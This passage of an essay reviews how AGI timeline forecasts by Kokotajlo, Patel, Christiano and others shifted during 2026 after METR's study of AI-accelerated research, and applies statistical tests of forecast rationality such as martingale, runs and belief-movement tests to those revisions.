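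METR's study was only one of his reasons. Anthropic had reported that Claude was leading over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AI had also solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had pointed out that AI showed little sign of being able to ask powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replied that AI research depends less on that ability. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company can use any method that makes its models better, so it can achieve a lot by persistently trying combinations of known ideas.

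In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models' poor ability to learn limits how productive they are. But he changed his mind about whether AI must overcome this limit before it can automate AI research. The automated research might then produce models that learn better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Since this is below 50%, his median was still later than November 2027. Christiano also said that a once hypothetical future risk had become a severe one over the next six to 12 months.

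Some of these changes influenced others. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's interview as adding to a shortening of timelines that was already under way. Patel's essay and *AI 2027* both relied on METR's study, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel with his essay. The changes are therefore not independent confirmations that AGI is closer, regardless of how many people made them.

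Other forecasters moved less. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Forethought had earlier put his median for automating remote work at 2045, so even his long timeline may have shortened, although the two milestones differ.

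### A late correction or a new overreaction

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that many people were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why anyone needed METR to confirm that AI companies' research was speeding up. The companies had already said so, and six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic had put the speed-up in progress at 1.5 or more.

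The August update supports this criticism, because the team had much of the evidence but gave it little weight. Anthropic's staff surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Even after allowing for one unusually good model, that implied a doubling time of three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower, and he set uplift at 2 instead of 4. Halstead had also noted early results from another research group in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on checkable tasks.

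There were still good reasons to be careful. METR's 2025 trial had found that programmers could think AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Public models also looked less alarming than Anthropic's internal ones. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos had brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. People who have ignored evidence for too long can overreact when they finally accept it. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

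Wiblin had already warned 80,000 Hours readers of an overreaction in February. He said that some of the new excitement was probably "hype feeding on itself", and that opinion would probably change more than AI's abilities had. A few weeks before that, he had said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, though he could imagine it in 2028 and found 2029 or 2030 plausible.

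Wiblin also said in February that nobody knew whether AI progress had sped up or whether models had merely become good enough for people to use widely. METR's study suggests that progress at Anthropic had been speeding up since the previous October. So the excitement had a real cause, though it may still have been stronger than the evidence justified. Wiblin's doubts about 2027 remain untested.

Company revenue provides some evidence that doesn't depend on forecasters' feelings. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither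 company's did. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

### How well each explanation anticipated the turn

The return to earlier dates counts against the simplest hype explanation, that the early dates were an overshoot and the later ones a correction. If that were right, forecasters shouldn't have moved back so soon on detailed evidence of faster progress. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 before his timeline lengthened. In November 2026, at least one member of the team again thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2028.

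A second boom could still explain the return to earlier dates. The April change partly reflected how impressive one model seemed, and the November change followed a striking study whose best evidence most readers could not see. But explaining each change in direction as another boom or bust does not amount to predicting any of them.

The return to earlier dates partly supports the view that forecasters were responding to evidence. The *AI 2027* forecasters cited new measurements as reasons for most of their 2026 changes. The view could not have predicted which way dates would move, because rational revisions shouldn't be predictable from past ones. However, some expectations behind the later dates turned out to be wrong, including Redwood Research's suggestion, in Greenblatt's August 2025 post, that the fast growth in time horizons might not last.

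Even a justified correction can make a forecast less accurate. The largest delay in the forecasting team's December 2025 model came from assuming that AI would at first help less with research, a change made partly to correct a coding mistake. Yet METR's study suggests that AI was soon helping far more than the corrected model predicted. The team calculated that, on this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The old model's mistakes may have partly offset something else it left out.

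The fluctuation view was the only one that clearly implied a return to earlier dates, and it explains April and August fairly well. Time horizons kept growing quickly, forecasters stopped expecting them to slow, and then a few more months of similar progress changed their forecasts little. The view explains November less well because, if METR is right, AI progress at Anthropic had become faster than its old trend, and the authors moved their dates in response.

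The November forecasts will be easier to test than most. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, and no deliberate slowdown, the forecast dates will look too early. If companies or governments do slow development, a late arrival won't count against the forecasts, because they don't cover that case.

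## Whether the revisions can be told apart from chance

Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts moved earlier for several years, later for about a year, and then earlier again. This pattern may come from the way he handles evidence, or it may only reflect the order in which good and bad news happened to arrive. Economists have tests that can sometimes distinguish these explanations, but the tests give weak results for AGI forecasts because the records are short and the forecasters all follow the same news.

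### The martingale condition

Let pₜ be the probability that a forecaster gives, at time t, to AGI arriving by a fixed date such as the end of 2030. If the forecaster is rational, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = pₜ

This is conservation of expected evidence in symbols, where E is the expected value, or weighted average. The expected revision is zero, whatever the forecaster has seen so far.

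The condition still allows a forecast to move steadily in one direction. A comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of Metaculus forecasts, describes a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a 0 within ten days. The probability starts at about 65%. If no 0 comes up, it falls to 61% after one day, 57% after two and 10% after nine. All these forecasts are correct, because each day's one-in-ten chance of a jump to 100% balances the more likely but smaller fall.

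### How far a median drifts on its own

Median dates do not have to obey the martingale condition. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a probability q of arriving in the coming year, and the year passes without it or any other news. The remaining probability is 1 − q, and the new median is the date that splits it in half. On the old forecast, the cumulative probability at that date was q + (1 − q)/2, or 50% plus half of q. To turn this into a length of time, one divides by the density f, the probability per year around the median:

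drift ≈ (q ÷ 2) ÷ f

If a forecast gives general AI a 3% chance of arriving in the first year and it doesn't arrive, the new median is the old 51.5th percentile. At a density of 8% a year around the median, that moves the median 0.19 years later, or just over two months. The Metaculus median moved by 28 months during 2025, about 12 times as far. The passage of time alone could have moved it that much at the same density only if forecasters had given general AI a 37% chance of arriving in 2025.

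The crowd's forecast was more spread out than in this example, so its median would have drifted further. In February 2025 the crowd put 25% on the period up to October 2026, and another 25% on the eight years from its median, April 2030, to April 2038. Spreading each 25% evenly over its period probably overstates the drift, since that puts a lot of probability on the first few months and little just after the median. Even so, over the four months to June the median would have drifted by only about ten months, and it actually moved by at least 33 months.

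The same assumptions would allow more drift over a longer period: a little over two years by January 2026, which is more than half of the 43-month rise. But the median rose by at most ten months after June, so either the real drift was much smaller or encouraging news offset some of it.

Some medians should recede much faster than in the first example. A forecaster might always give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 12 months, however long the wait has lasted, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The median is then always about 6.6 years away, so it recedes by a year every year, from August 2031 in January 2025 to August 2032 in January 2026. A journalist might report that the forecaster had become more pessimistic, even though the forecaster's view of AI had not changed and their probabilities for fixed dates still satisfied the martingale condition.

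Kokotajlo's median moved later by almost three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026. The passing of 2025 without AGI explains little of that change, because his most likely year was 2027. It could by itself cause a shift that large for a forecaster who had put a lot of probability on 2025.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

If forecasters use all the information they have, their past revisions should not help predict their next one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this by measuring the correlation between successive revisions. A correlation of zero is consistent with efficient forecasting. A positive correlation suggests that forecasters absorb news too slowly, so that one shortening of a timeline tends to be followed by another. A negative correlation suggests that they overreact and then have to reverse direction. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on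 forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation.

Random error alone also produces a negative correlation between successive revisions. Suppose a forecaster's real opinion never changes, but each published date contains an independent random error. If the first three errors are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the first revision is e₂ − e₁ and the second is e₃ − e₂. Both contain e₂, but with opposite signs, so an error that makes the first revision too large makes the second too small. If each error has variance σ², the revisions have a covariance of −σ² and each has a variance of 2σ², so their correlation is −0.5.

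Day-to-day forecasts on Metaculus show some of this noise. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that if the crowd's probability rose one day, it tended to fall the next. On the questions with the most forecasters, the correlation between one day's change and the next was slightly positive, perhaps 0.1, but it disappeared over two days. This is reassuring about the site in general but less informative about the AGI question, where the large changes took months.

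The AGI records are too short for a useful correlation test. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, by Nordhaus and Durlauf, covers about 1,200 revisions to economic forecasts from 1978 to 1982. Kokotajlo's published medians give 11 revisions, which make ten successive pairs. With ten pairs, a correlation would have to be above about 0.6 or below about -0.6 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. Two revisions in 2020, of about 20 years each, would also dominate the calculation, and both depend on medians that the AI Futures Project had to infer.

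*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) found it useful to combine several events when each has only a few forecasts. AGI is only one event, so researchers would need to add questions about narrower milestones, and they would then also be testing how people forecast those.

### Whether revisions go far enough

A different test compares revisions with what eventually happens. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used this relationship:

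outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + unpredictable error

If b is zero, the size of a revision does not help predict the remaining error. If b is positive, forecasters tend to revise in the right direction but not far enough, and if it is negative, they tend to go too far.

Suppose someone moves their AGI date from 2035 to 2031. If AGI arrives in 2029, they should have moved it by six years rather than four, which counts towards a positive b. If AGI arrives in 2033, they should have moved it by only two years, which counts towards a negative b. One case could easily be luck, so the test needs many forecasts and outcomes.

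Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence, in data from the United States and other countries, that forecasts adjust slowly to new information. This can happen even if everyone is rational. Suppose 40% of a crowd don't look at a question in a given month and everyone else updates correctly. The average forecast then moves only 60% of the way to where it should be. The remaining movement is two-thirds as large as the movement so far, so b is about 0.67.

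According to *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko think their results are more likely due to limited information than to irrationality. But Jeff Fuhrer, who studied individual answers to three surveys of consumers and professional forecasters, found that people also underreact to new information in their own forecasts. For AGI, a slow-moving Metaculus median could mean only that many forecasters rarely return to the question. That explanation is less likely to apply to Kokotajlo's medians, which all come from one person who follows the subject full time.

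AGI hasn't arrived, so there are no forecast errors to measure and nobody can run this test yet. Using a later forecast in place of the outcome would be a version of Nordhaus's test, and it would assume that the later forecast is closer to the truth. On that assumption, Kokotajlo overreacted in 2025, because his dates moved back in 2026.

### Whether forecasters move more than they learn

Another test needs no outcome at all. People should change their minds because they are learning something, and learning should, on average, make them more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, made this idea precise for probabilities of yes-or-no events. They measured two quantities:

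- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)².
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is its starting value minus its final value.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins tossed in turn. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

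The result follows from the martingale condition. For one revision from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster knows p, and q will equal p on average, so the expression averages zero. Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction on average when probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, as they do if people go too far in one direction and then retreat.

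In Augenblick and Rabin's model, overreacting to new evidence produces too much movement, and underreacting produces too little. Even experienced forecasters don't pass the test perfectly. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014, movement was about 20% greater than uncertainty reduction. On the sports betting exchange Betfair, the two were close to equal after very rapid price changes were removed from the data.

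The test needs repeated probabilities for the same event by the same date, which few AGI forecasters have published. Greenblatt has, and the table uses the figures he published through Redwood Research for full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029. These three figures are only enough to illustrate the method.

| Date of forecast | Probability p | Uncertainty p(1 − p) | Squared change in p |
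|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 0.1875 | – |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0100 |
| April 2026 | 26% | 0.1924 | 0.0121 |

Greenblatt's total movement was 0.0221, and his uncertainty rose by 0.0049, so movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 0.027. He had changed his mind twice and ended up no more certain than when he started. That looks a little like overreaction, but the result depends on small differences in his last answer. If he had said 22% in April instead of 26%, there would have been almost no excess, and at 20% movement would have fallen short of the reduction in uncertainty. Greenblatt called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" in the April post for Redwood Research.

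A rational forecaster will also end some periods less certain than before, because the equality holds only on average. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when coding would be automated. The project replied that it should on average, but uncertainty could easily increase if timelines lengthened, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

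Greenblatt's forecasts moved far too little to reject rationality from his record alone. Augenblick and Rabin derived a limit that a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed no more than 5% of the time. For someone who starts at 25%, the limit is about 2.35. Each ten-point revision adds 0.01, so Greenblatt would need about 235 of them to reach it. The limit is deliberately cautious. Augenblick and Rabin's main test, which combines many forecasts, is more sensitive, but they advise using it only when total movement is at least 3.

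Their method can't detect from dates alone whether a forecast has moved too much. Repeated large swings in a rational forecaster's probability are bound to be rare because it must stay between 0% and 100%, but an expected date has no such limits. A forecaster who thinks AGI might be 200 years away could reasonably move their average date by decades after one discovery, whereas someone certain that it will arrive between 2028 and 2032 could not.

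We therefore also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the date. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement in a forecaster's mean equals the expected fall in the variance of their forecast. The Metaculus quartiles allow a rough comparison of the two. If the crowd's forecast had been bell-shaped, its variance would have fallen by about 33 squared years, from about 73 in February 2025 to about 40 in the second half of 2026. The squared changes recorded in the median add up to less than 20 squared years, so there is no sign of too much movement.

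That calculation is very rough, since AGI forecasts are not bell-shaped. Much of their variance comes from distant dates, which the quartiles don't reflect. But it shows that a shift of three or four years can be unremarkable when the middle half of a forecast spans more than 11 years.

### What each explanation would look like in the tests

The table shows what each explanation of the 2025 revisions would predict if there were enough data. The two versions of the fluctuation view, random noise and slow acceptance of faster progress, have separate rows because they imply different results.

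| Explanation | Correlation between successive revisions | Slope b of errors on revisions | Movement compared with uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype, then correction | Positive while a mood lasts, negative when it turns | Negative | Greater |
| Justified response to evidence | Zero | Zero | Equal on average |
| Fluctuation from noise | Negative | Negative | Greater |
| Fluctuation from slow acceptance of a trend | Positive | Positive | Smaller |

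Hype and noise would be hard to tell apart because both make forecasters move too far and then go back, so two of the tests would give the same result for either. Only the correlation between successive revisions might separate them, because a change of mood, unlike independent errors, can last for several revisions.

The same people may also overreact to some evidence and underreact to the rest. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. AGI forecasters who do this might change their dates too readily after one disappointing product launch, but respond too little to years of fast growth in time horizons. In a test that averages all their revisions, these errors could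 partly cancel out and make the forecasters seem more rational than they were.

### Runs in Kokotajlo's forecasts

A simpler test, the runs test, uses the order of the revisions and ignores their size. A run is an unbroken series of revisions in the same direction. The test counts the runs and calculates how often a random order would produce so few.

According to the history published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved 11 times between 2018 and November 2026, seven times to an earlier date and four times to a later one. The moves came in three runs: four to earlier dates by December 2022, four to later dates between February 2025 and January 2026, and three to earlier dates in April, August and November 2026.

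Seven earlier and four later revisions can be arranged in 330 ways. If the order is random, each arrangement is equally likely, and the average number of runs is about six. Two arrangements have only two runs, with all the earlier revisions on one side and all the later ones on the other. Nine have three runs: six with all the later revisions between two groups of earlier ones, as in Kokotajlo's record, and three with the reverse. So 11 of the 330 arrangements have three runs or fewer, a probability of about 3%.

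This figure depends on several doubtful revisions. Kokotajlo's forecasts of August and November 2025 may be the same forecast in different words. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made only a small change, part of which may have come from assuming no slowdown. The two earliest revisions depend on inferred medians. The table shows how leaving out these revisions affects the figure.

| Revisions left out | Earlier | Later | Arrangements with three runs or fewer | Probability |
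|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 11 of 330 | 3% |
| November 2025 | 7 | 3 | 10 of 120 | 8% |
| August 2026 | 6 | 4 | 10 of 210 | 5% |
| The two in 2020 | 5 | 4 | 9 of 126 | 7% |
| All four | 4 | 3 | 7 of 35 | 20% |

Kokotajlo's record still doesn't look like pure noise. If three successive dates differ only by random error, the second is equally likely to be the earliest, the middle or the latest. The forecast changes direction whenever the second date is the earliest or the latest, so it should reverse two times out of three. Eleven revisions would then form between seven and eight runs on average, more than in a random order and far more than Kokotajlo's three.

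A forecaster who updates gradually would be expected to produce long runs of revisions in the same direction. Suppose strong evidence should move a forecaster's median four years earlier, but they move it one year at a time because each step feels large enough. One piece of news then produces four revisions. When the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo said he expected to shorten his timeline within a few months. His remark is more direct evidence of gradual updating than the runs are.

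Other causes can produce long runs too. A shared mood could keep a forecaster revising in one direction until the mood changed. Good or bad news can also come in streaks by luck, and a rational forecaster would update on it. The test is therefore evidence against noise in Kokotajlo's case, but it can't distinguish gradual updating from hype or a justified response to evidence.

Choosing his record after seeing the pattern also makes the 3% weaker evidence. His forecasts attracted attention partly because they had reversed so clearly. If 15 independent forecasters each had a 3.3% chance of producing a record with so few runs, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 40%. Someone who then tested only that forecaster's record would get a striking result because of how it was selected.

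If January 2026 counts as no change, Lifland's median moved earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier three more times. That is also three runs, but it is weak evidence that the order wasn't random. With only two later revisions among ten, 22% of random orders have three runs or fewer.

### Many forecasters, few independent records

Combining many forecasters' records would help only if they had changed their minds for different reasons. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a version of FutureSearch's chart of 15 people and groups, links the shifts they shared to the companies that stood out in each period. Forecast dates moved earlier during the "OpenAI/ChatGPT era" of 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were prominent, and earlier again in the "Anthropic era" of 2026. Whether or not the companies caused these shifts, the forecasters were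 reacting to many of the same events.

If the revisions of n forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is, by a standard formula, only as informative as that of n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent forecasters. With 15 forecasters and a made-up correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions are probably more correlated than most, since the two build their models together and discuss each other's arguments.

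The chart's creator noted that rational people shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update, but still took other people's past revisions as a reason to update immediately. Such updating makes forecasts even less independent, because people revise in response to each other.

A forecast can appear to change when only the definition of the predicted event has changed. Besides his November 2020 forecast of a "point of no return", Kokotajlo's record includes a 2018 answer to a Metaculus question about machines matching human intelligence, and a forecast from November 2023 of when AI could automate 99% of jobs that were then fully remote. The AI Futures Project treats all of these as forecasts of roughly the same thing. The differences in definition hardly matter for a change of 20 years, but they could easily account for a change of one year.

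Rounding can hide some revisions and exaggerate others. Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median in December 2022 and was still giving it in January 2025. With the figures from the first drift example, the passage of time alone would have moved his median about five months over those two years, which a whole-year forecast might not show. When he changed from 2027 to 2028, his actual median could have moved by anything from a few days to almost two years. A runs test counts a move of any size as one revision. Augenblick and Rabin found that moderate rounding has little effect on their test, but that large errors make forecasters seem to move too much.

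Even the arrival of AGI would not provide much data, because every forecast's error would be measured against the same date. If an unexpected discovery brought AGI forward by three years, everyone who had given a later date would look too cautious, and nobody could observe when AGI would have arrived without the discovery.

Forecasts that resolve within months, such as those of test scores or company revenue, would show sooner whether a forecaster tends to overreact. That tendency may well carry over to longer-range questions. In the geopolitical forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin studied, people who moved their probabilities unusually far on one event tended to do so on others.
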